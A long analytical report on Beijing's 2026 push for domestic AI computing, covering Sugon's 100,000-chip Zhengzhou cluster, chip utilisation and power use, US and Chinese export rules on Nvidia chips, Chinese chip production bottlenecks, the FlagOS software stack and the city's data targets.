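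Chinese manufacturers have responded with supernodes. In an ordinary AI server, chips link directly only to other chips in the same box, and data for another server takes a slower route through processors and network cards. In a supernode, all the chips link directly to each other. Zhou Tao, who runs Lenovo's server business in China, said in China Daily's *Supernodes emerging as new standard for computing power* (2026) that supernodes improve efficiency by more than 30 percent. The figure comes from a seller, and Zhou did not say what task it applies to.

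Sugon's supernode holds 640 chips in one cabinet, and 16 supernodes make up a 10,240-chip cluster. In a May 2026 reply to the Shanghai Stock Exchange, which had questioned its plans to raise money, Sugon said the supernode had passed a stability test of more than 30 days. At the failure rate in the example above, about ten of the 640 chips would have failed in that time, so the test is not trivial. But 100,000 chips fill about 156 cabinets, and a test of one cannot show how well they all work together.

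### What a chip count leaves out

A cluster of 100,000 chips rated at 0.4 petaflops each would have a theoretical capacity of 40,000 petaflops. This is two-thirds of the 60,000 petaflops that the Beijing Municipal Government reported for the whole city at the end of 2025. The 0.4 figure is illustrative but realistic, since Tianyi Cloud's results imply a rating of roughly 0.34 petaflops for the Ascend chips it used, given that training takes about six calculations per parameter for each token.

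Newer chips have much higher ratings, partly because manufacturers quote those ratings at lower precision. Precision is the number of bits a chip uses to store each number, and chips can process shorter numbers faster. Scientific simulations often need 64 bits, while AI models can run with 16, eight or even four. Huawei's newest supernode links 1,024 chips and delivers 1 exaflops with 8-bit numbers and 2 exaflops with 4-bit ones, as Yang Jie (2026) reported in *WAIC 2026“超节点”密集登场 国产AI基础设施迈向系统级竞争时代*.

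| Chip | Petaflops per chip | Petaflops for 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Illustrative chip | 0.4 | 40,000 |
| Sugon's 10,240-chip cluster, precision not given | about 0.49 | about 49,000 |
| Huawei's newest supernode, 8-bit | about 0.98 | about 98,000 |
| Huawei's newest supernode, 4-bit | about 1.95 | about 195,000 |

The city's target doesn't specify a minimum performance rating for the chips or the numerical precision at which to measure it. Two clusters could both meet the target even if one had several times the computing power of the other.

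The theoretical figures also hold only if every chip works at full speed all the time, which never happens in practice. Engineers therefore measure utilisation, the share of the chips' rated speed that goes into the calculations the model needs. ZOMI, who publishes teaching slides on AI infrastructure, divides the losses into those inside a machine, where chips wait for data from memory or for badly scheduled tasks, and those between machines, where chips wait for the network. The losses between machines grow with the size of the cluster.

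Tianyi Cloud reached 44 percent utilisation on its 1,152 chips. Moore Threads, a Beijing chip designer, reported 60 percent for a cluster of 10,000 of its own chips when training "dense" models, which use all their parameters for every token, and 40 percent for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some. The cluster spent more than 90 percent of its time on effective training, according to Huanqiu, a Chinese news site.

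If the illustrative cluster of 100,000 chips performed as well as Moore Threads' cluster on mixture-of-experts models, it would deliver 40 percent of its 40,000 petaflops for 90 percent of the time, or about 14,400 petaflops on average. A cluster with 60 percent utilisation could match that with a third fewer chips. The number of chips is therefore a poor measure of how much computing a cluster can do, although it is a fair measure of how hard the cluster was to build.

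### Sugon 8000, the first all-Chinese cluster of this size

The Zhengzhou cluster's full name is Sugon 8000 (Dengfeng). Sugon finished designing it in 2024 and did the construction work in 2025, according to *首个全国产十万卡AI超集群落地！对话中科曙光高级副总裁李斌* (2026), a report by the technology site Zhidongxi. The cluster began trial operation with 30,000 chips in February 2026, grew to 60,000 in April and reached 100,000 in June. In *China doubles ‘AI for science’ computing scale in 2 months*, Chik described the cluster as it stood in April as China's largest AI cluster for scientific research and noted that it used no American chips.

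The cluster contains six kinds of chip developed in China, including some designed by Hygon. Xinhua's *我国全国产十万卡AI超集群落成* (2026) describes the chips, computing system, storage and network as domestic designs, a description that doesn't specify who manufactured the chips. The chips can work at any precision from 64 bits down to eight, because Sugon built the cluster for scientific simulation as well as AI.

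Sugon does not seem to have published a total performance figure for the 100,000-chip cluster. Sugon's 10,240-chip cluster has just over 5 exaflops, so 100,000 of the same chips would have about 49 exaflops. Bu Jingde, an engineer at a national research centre for high-performance computers, said in CCTV News's *首个全国产10万卡AI超集群投用 全国算力“一张网”加速成形* (2026) that the larger cluster can do in one second what all of humanity could calculate in 200 years. That would be about 50 exaflops if 8 billion people each did one calculation a second, which is close to the first estimate. Neither figure comes with a stated numerical precision.

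Sugon developed the network, scaleFabric, itself. It lets one machine read another's memory without involving the other's processor. Each connection carries 400 gigabits a second with a delay of 0.9 microseconds, and a single network can connect more than 110,000 chips. Before scaleFabric, a few foreign companies dominated this technology, according to China Daily's *China launches largest AI4S computing cluster with 60,000 chips* (2026). In June 2026, Sugon's storage system, ParaStor, came first in two categories of IO500, an international ranking of storage speed.

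Sugon cools the computing equipment by submerging it in a fluorinated liquid that boils at about 50°C. The equipment runs at 80 to 90°C, so the liquid around it boils and carries the heat away as vapour. Pipes take the vapour to a condenser, where it turns back into liquid and returns to the tank. Yang Lin, an analyst at Guotai Haitong Securities, told Yang Jie that in clusters of 100,000 chips, spending on networks, cooling, power and cabinets has for the first time overtaken spending on the AI chips.

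Sugon 8000 was fully loaded within a week of its launch, according to People's Daily. It processed more than 150,000 jobs on an average day and over 500,000 on the busiest. A hundred thousand chips provide 2.4 million chip-hours a day, so the average job must have been small, using at most 16 chip-hours, such as 16 chips for one hour. Engineers had adapted more than 300 applications to the cluster, in fields such as weather forecasting, drug development and oil and gas exploration. Over 70 of these applications could use 10,000 chips at once. The largest scientific tasks included a trillion-atom simulation of water molecules.

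The results for training AI models are much more modest. Li admitted to Yang Jie that no large model could yet run on all 100,000 chips. Li said that engineering problems remained and that a model given 100,000 chips would hardly perform better, so Sugon needed to work with model developers on their algorithms. This is what the assembly-line calculation above would predict. Leading Chinese AI companies had fully trained models, including a language model and a world model, on about 10,000 of the chips. Sugon has apparently not published the utilisation in those runs.

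Sugon 8000 may be better described as about ten clusters on one network. In its reply to the stock exchange, Sugon described the 60,000-chip stage as six clusters of 10,000 chips. This arrangement suits a public facility that runs many separate jobs for universities and companies, and it also suits running finished models for users. Li estimated that the whole cluster could handle 5 to 10 percent of China's demand for tokens. But it has not yet shown that Chinese chips can train a single model at a scale of 100,000 chips.

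### The largest clusters abroad

Liu Xi, an analyst at Guohai Securities, told Yang Jie that Sugon 8000 puts China's ability to build very large clusters on a par with the most advanced countries. By number of chips, China is about two years behind. The American company xAI had a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips in 2024. Each H100 is rated at about 1 petaflops at 16 bits, twice as much as Sugon's chips.

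The largest clusters have since grown a great deal. Electricity is a better way to compare them because chips differ so much. Colossus 2, a newer xAI data centre in the United States, can draw roughly 1,000 megawatts. Sugon's cooling can handle cabinets of about one megawatt each, according to the company announcement in Jinri Redian's *曙光8000正式落成，国产AI基础设施正式迈入十万卡时代* (2026). If all 156 cabinets used that much, which is probably an overestimate, Sugon 8000 would draw about a sixth as much power as Colossus 2. American chips also do more calculations per watt, so the gap in computing power is likely to be wider.

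### The second system and Beijing's target

On the day of the launch, Sugon agreed to work with the AI for Science Institute in Beijing to develop and build a second all-Chinese system of 100,000 chips. This is the closest thing to a named project that could meet the city's target, but neither Xinhua's report nor the announcement of the agreement names a site. Li told Zhidongxi only that the new system would probably focus more on AI for science, and that Sugon hoped to adapt the design to the algorithms leading scientists expect to use.

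The city has not published the rule that would determine whether the second system counts towards the target. The target does not specify that the cluster must be within the city limits. If the second system is in Beijing, it would clearly count. If it is in a neighbouring province but a Beijing institute runs it, the city would have a reasonable case for counting it, since the city's computing plans already include sites elsewhere. Counting Sugon 8000 itself would be much harder to justify, because it belongs to a national network and is based in Henan.

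Timing may be a bigger obstacle than location. After a design phase, the first system took about 18 months to build, from the start of construction in 2025 to the last chips in June 2026. If the second takes 18 months from the agreement in July 2026, it will be ready around January 2028, just as the two-year Beijing plan ends. Sugon could build the second one faster because it has already solved many of the problems, but a new design and an unsettled site could offset the time saved.

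### What Beijing itself added in 2026

Beijing added 38,000 petaflops of computing capacity in 2025, which brought its total to 60,000. It added another 30,000 in the first nine months of 2026, according to Beijing News's *GDP增5.2%背后 北京做了哪些事？* (2026), a report on a press conference by the city's Development and Reform Commission. If no old equipment was retired, Beijing had about 90,000 petaflops by the end of September.

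Zhang Jinrui of the city's economy and information technology bureau announced a target of about 200,000 petaflops by 2027 (CGTN, *Beijing targets 200,000 petaflops of computing capacity by 2027*, 2026). If the deadline is the end of that year, the city would need to add about 7,300 petaflops a month from October 2026, compared with 3,300 a month so far in 2026. The target may be easier to reach than that, because Zhang presented it together with plans for clusters in other provinces, some of which may count towards it.

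China had 1.59 million petaflops of AI computing at the end of 2025, according to CCPIT's *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026), and Beijing's 60,000 was less than 4 percent of that. The national total had grown to almost 2.2 million by the end of June 2026. Beijing accounts for more than a third of the national AI industry's revenue, so its companies evidently do much of their computing elsewhere.

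At the October press conference, the officials also reported that the city's largest supernode computing centre using Chinese chips had gone into service. They did not name the centre or say how many chips it has, and it is unclear whether the 30,000 petaflops came from this centre alone or from the whole city. Either way, the centre is probably well short of the 100,000-chip target. Even if it supplied all 30,000 petaflops with chips of only 0.4 petaflops each, it would have 75,000 chips. With chips like those in Huawei's newest supernode, it would need only about 31,000.

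Other projects are smaller. In March 2025, the city's largest single cluster had just over 10,000 petaflops, according to Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing's Largest Single Intelligent Computing Cluster Unveiled* (2025). In July 2026, Huawei and a Beijing company, Beidian Shuzhi, opened a test platform for Huawei's supernodes in Chaoyang District. Beidian Shuzhi, which runs the computing centre there, claims it can support clusters of 10,000 or more Chinese chips of various makes, according to China.com's *引领超节点趋势！北电数智&华为中国区OpenLab联合启用昇腾超节点迭代验证平台* (2026). A cluster of 10,000 chips would be a tenth of the target size, and the test platform is mainly for checking whether models run properly on the hardware.

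The city's September 2026 digital economy plan, which covers 2026 to 2030, calls for raising the "capability to build" clusters of 100,000 chips, and for using the computing hub that Beijing shares with Tianjin and Hebei to test Chinese technology faster. It neither reports that such a cluster exists nor sets a date for one. This wording is also weaker than the target in the January plan, because the city could improve its capability without completing a cluster.

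The city has not publicly reported meeting the target. Officials listed the year's achievements in computing at the October press conference, which would have been an obvious occasion to announce it. The city still has more than a year to meet the January target, but doing so now depends on a project it has not yet publicly identified.

### Electricity and the move out of the city

CGTN named energy supply as a key constraint on further growth in Beijing's computing. Data centres need electricity for cooling and other equipment as well as for the computers. Engineers measure this overhead with power usage effectiveness (PUE), the total electricity a data centre uses divided by the amount that reaches the computers. A data centre with no overhead would have a PUE of 1.

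The computers in a cluster of 100,000 chips might draw roughly 100 megawatts, a figure used here for illustration. The cluster would need 140 megawatts in total at a PUE of 1.40, the 2025 average for Beijing's existing data centres, and 104 megawatts at the 1.04 that Sugon reports for Zhengzhou. The difference over a year is about 315 million kilowatt-hours.

The city's binding target is to get existing data centres below a PUE of 1.35 by 2030. This is a modest improvement, and less strict than the limit of 1.25 for upgraded data centres in the city's 2024 computing plan, as summarised by China Policy. The newer target may be looser because it covers all existing data centres, including old ones that are hard to improve. For new large data centres, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology wants a PUE below 1.2 by 2030, according to CCTV's *十万卡集群将越来越多！事关国产算力，重磅部署* (2026). The same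 national plan calls for "orderly" construction of clusters of 10,000, 100,000 or more chips. In 2026 Beijing was due to upgrade 40 data centres and charge higher electricity prices to those that exceed its limits on energy use.

New AI computing centres must also run entirely on green electricity. Beijing has to import much of its green electricity from other regions, and expected to bring in at least 49 billion kilowatt-hours in 2026. The 100-megawatt cluster, with a PUE of 1.35, would use about 1.2 billion kilowatt-hours a year, or 2.4 percent of that. Beijing could therefore supply one cluster, but it wants several, and it is often easier to put the computers near the wind and solar farms than to bring the power to the capital.

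Beijing's solution is the "Galaxy Computing Corridor", a chain of very large clusters. It runs from the city's outer districts of Yanqing and Changping, through Wuqing in Tianjin and Zhangjiakou and Langfang in Hebei, to Inner Mongolia and Shanxi. By the end of September 2026, officials had lined up 31 major data centre projects for the corridor. The city also encourages internet and telecom companies to build further west, in Ningxia and Qinghai, where renewable energy is plentiful.

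Some of Beijing's best-known models already depend on distant data centres. In August 2026 Alibaba began renting out supernodes of 64 Chinese chips from Ulanqab in Inner Mongolia, and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 was one of the first models to run on them (Zhang Zhen, *国产算力基建加速落地！阿里云超节点实例上线*, 2026). The distance hardly matters for a chatbot. Beijing's limits on network delay are 1 millisecond within the city, 3 milliseconds for the surrounding area and 5 milliseconds for the west, all too short for a user to notice.

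For training a single model, however, 5 milliseconds is a long delay. It is more than 5,000 times the 0.9 microseconds between machines in Zhengzhou, and chips that exchange results many times in every round would spend much of their time waiting. The city could reach 100,000 by counting chips along the corridor, but they would not work as one cluster in the usual sense. That would require putting them in one place, and the places with the most room and power are mostly outside Beijing.

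## The supply of Chinese chips and the software that runs them

Beijing's plan calls for Chinese chips because the American government and China's central government both limit how many foreign chips Chinese companies can buy. On 17 November 2026, Nvidia, the American company that dominates the world market for AI chips, announced that it had stopped shipping its licensed chips to China. Colette Kress, its interim chief executive, did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

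### What the United States allows

Since 2022, American export controls have limited China's access to advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. The main exception in 2026 was Nvidia's H200, a Hopper-generation chip older than the company's Blackwell chips. In January the US government began to consider H200 exports case by case, and it approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, pressed staff to speed up approvals, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October.

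Chinese companies have also rented Nvidia chips in data centres abroad. An American rule restricted this from 19 November. BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to stop companies from using remote access to get around the limits on physical shipments. Exporters now need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing to companies headquartered in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

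BIS set the threshold low, at 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed in trillions of calculations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. An H200 does about 989 trillion 16-bit calculations a second, or about 15,800 units, so the limit is roughly 760 chips, less than 1 percent of the number in the cluster Beijing wants. Data centres that share work over a network count together, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by spreading chips over several sites. Operators already above the limit have until mid-February 2027 to obtain a licence.

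The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the buyer is American-owned. Nvidia had begun pressing its customers before that. *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that Nvidia wanted foreign cloud providers to earn at least 51 percent of their revenue outside China. Chinese developers who lose access abroad will need more computing at home.

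### What China allows

By November 2026, China's import policy was holding back H200 sales at least as much as American policy. About 600,000 of the chips were in Hong Kong, pending the central government's approval of large-scale imports, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Several large internet companies had each received only about 10,000.

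At about 1 petaflops each, the 600,000 H200s in the stockpile would give Chinese developers more than six times the roughly 90,000 petaflops of computing that Beijing had at the end of September, and over a quarter of the national total in June. The 600,000 figure comes from unnamed sources and is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. If Nvidia had sold all the chips in the quarter to October, the 2.4 billion dollars would come to only 4,000 dollars a chip, far below their price. Nvidia must have sold most of them at other times, or not yet recorded the sales.

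In July, Chinese officials told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy limited numbers of Nvidia H200s for training but should prefer Chinese chips for inference, which means running a finished model. Total approvals might come to fewer than 200,000 chips. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) put each company's American allowance at up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. Hong Kong lacks the electricity to run them, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*.

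Prices in the unofficial market show how much companies still want Nvidia's chips. By the end of October, a seller in mainland China was asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. AsiaOne reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 cards, weaker Nvidia products that comply with the export controls. The order had a list price of over 35 billion dollars.

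The restrictions are stricter for data centres with state funding. Reuters reported in November 2025 that the central government had told them to use only Chinese AI chips. Projects less than 30 percent complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them, while officials would decide on more advanced projects case by case.

A larger national programme may follow. Constantin (2026), in *China drafts a $295bn AI data-centre plan to shut out Nvidia*, described a draft plan by the National Development and Reform Commission, the central planning agency, to spend about 2 trillion yuan over five years on a national network of AI data centres. Chinese suppliers would have to provide at least 80 percent of the core technology, including AI chips. The article relies on Bloomberg's unnamed sources, and the final terms could differ.

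### From a design to a finished chip

Engineers use specialised software to design an AI chip and test the design. A foundry then prints the circuits on silicon wafers. Another factory makes high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is stacks of memory chips that deliver data very quickly. In the last step, called packaging, a company mounts the processor and the memory side by side and connects them with thousands of tiny wires.

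Beijing is strongest in chip design. Cambricon, Moore Threads and Baidu's chip company Kunlunxin are based there, while Huawei is in Shenzhen and Hygon is registered in Tianjin. Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Chipmakers Turn to Domestic Suppliers Amid Tighter US Export Controls* notes that Moore Threads and its Shanghai rivals Biren, MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX have no factories of their own. They therefore compete for the same foundry capacity.

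Fabrication is much harder to do without foreign technology. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, stopped making advanced AI chips for Chinese customers in late 2024 under American pressure. Most Chinese designers now depend on SMIC, China's leading foundry. SMIC cannot buy the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits, so it has to print each fine layer in several passes with older machines. Each extra pass takes time and makes defects more likely.

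AI chips are so large that defects ruin an especially high share of them. Suppose a chip measures 6.5 square centimetres and about 80 fit on a wafer. With one defect per 10 square centimetres, scattered at random, about 52 percent of the chips would work. With one per 4 square centimetres, only about 20 percent would. The foundry would then get roughly 16 good chips from a wafer instead of 42 for the same machine time.

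High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is probably the main bottleneck in Chinese AI chip production. Samsung and SK Hynix of South Korea and Micron of the United States make nearly all the world's supply, and the US government restricted its sale to China in December 2024. Chinese companies bought large stocks beforehand, but these run down as chip production rises. CXMT, China's main HBM maker, started years behind. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in September 2025 that CXMT could make about 2 million HBM stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips, which use eight stacks each.

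Packaging is less of a bottleneck because China already has a large packaging industry, although the most advanced methods are still difficult. Better packaging can also ease the fabrication problem. In the example with one defect per 4 square centimetres, halving the chip's area would raise the share of working pieces from 20 to about 44 percent, and the packaging company could join two good halves. Huawei already builds the 910C from two pieces of silicon.

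The city's planners appear to have drawn similar conclusions. Their digital economy plan for 2026 to 2030 calls for progress in advanced packaging and chiplets, the small pieces of silicon that manufacturers combine in this way. It also covers chips that calculate inside their memory, which would reduce the need to move data. The plan calls for higher output and better manufacturing processes but sets no target for the number of chips.

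The November rule adds pressure on fabrication and packaging outside China. Foundries and packaging companies must presume that an advanced chip is a restricted data-centre chip unless BIS has approved its designer or they can show otherwise, and BIS has now narrowed the ways they can do so. Biren responded that it had replaced the affected parts and services with domestic or in-house ones. Iluvatar CoreX and Enflame, another Shanghai designer, said production was going to plan. These companies have an interest in reassuring investors, but if they already use Chinese foundries, the rule will affect them less than its wording suggests.

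### Estimates of output in 2026

There is no official count of Chinese AI chip production, and estimates for 2026 vary widely. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 Ascend 910Cs in 2026, and up to 1.6 million pieces of silicon for the whole Ascend range. If SemiAnalysis's estimate of Chinese memory supply is right, there would be enough for less than half that many 910Cs, although Huawei could make more with stocks of imported memory. In December 2025 Bloomberg reported that Cambricon hoped to deliver 500,000 chips in 2026, even though only about a fifth of its most advanced chips came out of the foundry working.

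All of these figures are plans or forecasts from before the year began. They also cover chips of very different computing power, so their total would not be useful. American officials have tended to give lower figures. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year.

Huawei could supply Beijing's cluster even if the lower production estimates are right. A cluster of 100,000 Ascend 910Cs would take about a sixth of the year's output if Huawei made 600,000, and 40 percent if it made 250,000. But the city would be competing for those chips with every other large project in the country.

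China's recent growth in computing suggests these numbers are small compared with demand. National AI computing capacity grew by about 600,000 petaflops in the first half of 2026. A full year of Huawei's planned 910C output, at roughly 0.8 petaflops a chip, would add 480,000. The rest must have come from other Chinese chips, from foreign ones or from machines that officials had not counted before.

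### How the chips compare with Nvidia's

A chip's most important properties are how fast it calculates, reads its memory and exchanges data with other chips. The table gives the makers' own ratings, which are maximum speeds.

| Chip | Petaflops at 16 bits | Petaflops at 8 bits | Memory (gigabytes) | Memory speed (terabytes a second) | Link to other chips (terabytes a second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
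| Nvidia H200 | about 1.0 | about 2.0 | 141 | 4.8 | 0.9 |
| Nvidia B300 (Blackwell) | about 2.3 | about 4.5 | up to 288 | 8 | 1.8 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | about 0.8 | about 1.5, whole numbers only | 128 | 3.2 | about 0.8 |
| Huawei Ascend 950PR, as announced | not given | 1.0 | 128 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| Moore Threads S5000 | not given | up to 1.0 | 80 | 1.6 | about 0.8 |

The 910C comes fairly close to Nvidia's H200, but Nvidia's newer B300 calculates almost three times as fast as the 910C and has more than twice the memory. Nvidia has also announced its next generation, Rubin, with memory almost three times as fast as the B300's.

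Cambricon, Kunlunxin and Hygon publish less about their chips. Analysts usually place Cambricon's Siyuan 590 and Kunlunxin's P800 near Nvidia's A100 in performance. The A100 is a 2020 chip with about 0.31 petaflops at 16 bits. Hygon supplied only some of the chips in the Zhengzhou cluster, so the cluster's average speed per chip may differ from the speed of Hygon's chips. In November 2025 Baidu said it would release Kunlunxin's M100, an inference chip, in 2026 and the M300, which can also train models, in 2027.

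Memory speed matters most when a model generates an answer, because the chip has to read all the parameters the model uses for each token. If a model uses 32 billion parameters per token, each stored in one byte, an H200 could read them 150 times a second, a 910C 100 times and a 950PR 50 times. These figures are also the maximum tokens per second for a single user. A chip serving many users at once can use each reading for all of them, but slow memory is still a disadvantage.

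Calculating speed matters more for reading a long question than for writing an answer, because the chip can process many of the question's tokens together. Huawei designed the 950PR for reading, with cheaper and slower memory, and announced a related chip, the 950DT, with faster memory for writing answers and for training. Having two chips is a sensible way to use scarce memory, but a count of "Ascend 950" chips would combine products designed for different jobs.

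On paper, Huawei leads only in the links between chips, where the 950PR is slightly faster than the B300. Huawei tries to make up for its weaker chips by connecting more of them in supernodes, which takes more electricity and cables and adds more parts that can fail. Kong and Li, two researchers at the National University of Singapore, argue in *From "Digital Foundations" to "AI Everywhere"* (2026) that Chinese firms across the industry can likewise deliver complete systems that meet companies' needs without matching foreign suppliers part by part.

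### Code written for Nvidia

A developer who switches from Nvidia to a Chinese chip also has to replace much of the software underneath the model. Since 2007 Nvidia has offered CUDA, a platform for programming its chips. Engineers use it to write operators, small programs that each do one calculation, such as multiplying two tables of numbers. A large model uses hundreds of operators, and training also needs software that divides the work among chips and passes results between them.

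Code written for Nvidia's CUDA platform does not run directly on other makers' chips, and even a correct translation may be slow because programmers tailor each calculation to the size of a chip's fast internal memory and the way its cores share work. Huawei's chips, for instance, have separate units for multiplying matrices and for simpler calculations, so the programmer has to plan how data moves between them. Moore Threads offers tools that convert CUDA code, while Huawei built its own platform, CANN. Kong and Li list the weaker developer communities around Chinese chips and the cost of moving software between incompatible systems among the industry's lasting problems.

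FlagOS is the main attempt by a Beijing institution to reduce this work. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence leads its development with chip makers, and the city's Development and Reform Commission supported version 1.5, which came out in September 2025. Lin Yonghua, the academy's chief engineer, called it an "operating system for large AI models", according to Ecns.cn's *The 2025 Artificial Intelligence Computing Conference Held in Beijing* (2025).

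FlagOS is designed so that engineers write each operator only once. Its FlagGems library contains operators written in Triton, an open-source language that describes a calculation without tying it to one chip. A compiler, FlagTree, then translates them into instructions for each maker's hardware. Supporting 200 operators on ten kinds of chip therefore requires 200 programs and ten versions of the last part of the compiler, instead of 2,000 separate programs. FlagScale divides training and inference among many chips, and FlagCX lets chips from different makers exchange data.

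The compiler is the difficult part because it has to generate fast code for every chip automatically, while a specialist writing for one chip can take advantage of all its peculiarities. Engineers may therefore still have to tune the most important operators by hand, which is some of the work FlagOS is meant to eliminate.

The best published test is a training run that the academy and Moore Threads reported in January 2026. They used a version of FlagOS to train RoboBrain 2.5, a model for controlling robots, on about 1,000 S5000 chips. The training error differed by less than 1 percent from that of a run on Nvidia chips. Going from 64 chips to 1,024 achieved more than 90 percent of the ideal speedup. This is good evidence that the software calculates correctly and works on a medium-sized cluster, but it doesn't show how much slower FlagOS is than hand-written code on the same chips, or how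 many weeks of work the move to those chips took.

The city wants to go beyond FlagOS by 2030. Its digital economy plan supports AI chips based on RISC-V, a set of basic instructions that anyone may use without a licence, and an operating system for AI agents. Its plan for advanced industries covers new Chinese computing architectures and calls for better AI system software. A centre led by the chip company Tsing Micro already works on "reconfigurable" chips. Software can rearrange the internal connections of these chips to suit each calculation. New architectures could reduce the dependence on Nvidia's way of designing chips, but in the short term each one is another design that the compiler has to support.

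### Training and running models on Chinese chips

Chinese chips can train large models from start to finish. In 2025 Huawei published details of Pangu Ultra, a model with 135 billion parameters that it trained on 13.2 trillion tokens, using 8,192 Ascend chips at above 50 percent utilisation. Training of this size takes about 1.07 × 10²⁵ calculations, so the run would have lasted about three months if each chip is rated at 0.34 petaflops. Huawei also trained a mixture-of-experts model with 718 billion parameters on about 6,000 Ascend chips, at 30 percent utilisation.

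Huawei had the advantage of training on chips its own engineers designed. Outside developers' experience is a better test of the chips, and their results are mixed. Zhipu trained its image model GLM-Image wholly on Ascend chips and released it in January 2026, but it has only about 16 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading language models. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had failed to complete a training run on Ascend chips, even with Huawei's engineers on site, and had gone back to Nvidia chips for training while using Ascend for inference.

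Later training runs, such as those in Zhengzhou, show that training on Chinese hardware is feasible, but not that it's the cheapest or quickest way to build a leading model. The officials who let companies buy H200s for training seem to hold a similar view.

Inference is easier to move to Chinese chips than training. A small group of chips can hold a finished model, and if one group fails, others can take over its users without going back to a checkpoint. Inference also uses fewer software operators, since it doesn't calculate how to adjust the model's parameters. Kimi K3 already runs on Chinese supernodes.

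But Chinese makers would have to produce a very large number of chips to take over all inference. In July 2026, Beijing Fabu reported that Doubao was processing more than 180 trillion tokens a day. If the model used 20 billion parameters per token, an assumption for illustration, this would take about 83,000 petaflops with every chip running at full speed all day, nearly as much computing as the whole city had at the end of September. Reusing earlier results would reduce the total, while idle time and slow memory would raise it.

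### What "basic" self-sufficiency could mean

Beijing has not published a measure for the plan's target of basic self-sufficiency in computing. The city could count the share of Chinese chips among new purchases, among all chips in its data centres, or in the computing that its companies use anywhere. The share of new purchases would be the easiest to raise, because restrictions on imports and state-funded projects push buyers towards Chinese chips. The share of computing that companies use would be the hardest, since it would include any Nvidia chips they rent abroad.

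At the July press conference, officials still described high-performance computing as in short supply. If the city bought only Chinese chips and its companies still had to wait for computing capacity, it would be independent of foreign chips but not self-sufficient in the ordinary sense.

The measures officials announced that day were mostly meant to make better use of the computing capacity the city already had. Officials promised support for specialised inference chips, for software that reuses earlier results and sends each task to a suitable model, and for getting more out of existing machines. They also promised more vouchers to help companies pay for computing. Vouchers affect which companies can afford scarce computing, but they increase the supply only if the extra demand leads someone to build more.

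The city will probably be able to claim basic self-sufficiency by January 2028 if it chooses a narrow measure, such as the share of Chinese chips in new data centres. It would have to make much more progress to claim that its leading developers no longer need foreign chips for training, and the orders for Nvidia products in 2026 suggest that they still do.

### Whether the restrictions hold the plan back

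People in the chip industry make both a pessimistic and an optimistic case about the restrictions. The pessimistic case is that the restrictions limit the chips and machines that Beijing's companies need most. An unnamed analyst told Yicai Global that the November rule could make it harder for chip designers to predict when they will get manufacturing capacity and how much, even if they have enough orders. Model developers pay more for computing or have less of it, so they can train fewer models and serve fewer customers.

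On the optimistic view, the restrictions give Chinese chip makers customers that Nvidia would otherwise have won. The same analyst expected the restrictions to speed up China's manufacturing technology and create opportunities for its foundries and its equipment and materials makers. Guaranteed sales give these companies money and a reason to invest. Developers who have to use Chinese chips also find faults in them and write software for them, which makes the chips more attractive to later buyers.

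Both American controls and the Chinese government now protect Chinese chip designers from foreign competition. The United States has been willing to license the H200 since January 2026, but the Chinese government withheld approval for large imports. Letting in the 600,000 chips from Hong Kong would have given Beijing's model developers more computing power, but Chinese designers would have faced much stronger competition. The government evidently accepts some shortage while it builds a stronger chip industry.

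Which effect is larger depends on whether Chinese chip makers are short of customers or of factories. In 2026 they seem to be short of factories. Enflame reported a healthy backlog of orders, H200 servers tripled in price, and the city complained of scarcity. When factories are full, turning away foreign chips brings in more orders but no more chips until new production lines open. Building and equipping them usually takes years, so the benefits may come mostly after the two-year plan ends.

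The trillion-yuan target counts revenue, which makes this trade-off harder to see. Cambricon, Moore Threads and Kunlunxin can earn more during a shortage by charging higher prices, and their sales would count towards the city's total. ByteDance, Moonshot AI and Zhipu need the same scarce computing to earn their own revenue. The restrictions help the plan only if the chip designers and their suppliers gain more than the model developers lose, and no public figures allow that comparison.

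## From data and model approval to paid applications

A chip maker is paid on delivery, but a model developer first has to collect data, train a model, get it through a regulatory review and find paying customers. The January plan has actions for almost all of these steps, but it sets numerical targets only for data and applications.

### What 100 petabytes could contain

The city does not appear to have defined "high-quality" in its target of 100 petabytes of new data. In September 2026, the city's digital economy plan still listed a standard for judging AI data quality among the documents to be written.

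Text alone could hardly fill the 100-petabyte target. Huawei trained Pangu Ultra on 13.2 trillion tokens, or about 50 terabytes at roughly four bytes a token, and the target is about 1,900 times as large. Most of the new data will therefore have to be video, medical images, sensor readings or scientific measurements.

The size of such data depends heavily on compression. An hour of high-definition video takes up about 2 gigabytes compressed and 670 gigabytes uncompressed, so about 50 million hours of compressed video or 150,000 hours of uncompressed video would meet the 100-petabyte target. A company can also add petabytes by keeping near-identical recordings or running a simulator overnight. The digital economy plan supports large-scale synthetic data, but the city has not announced whether such data counts toward the target.

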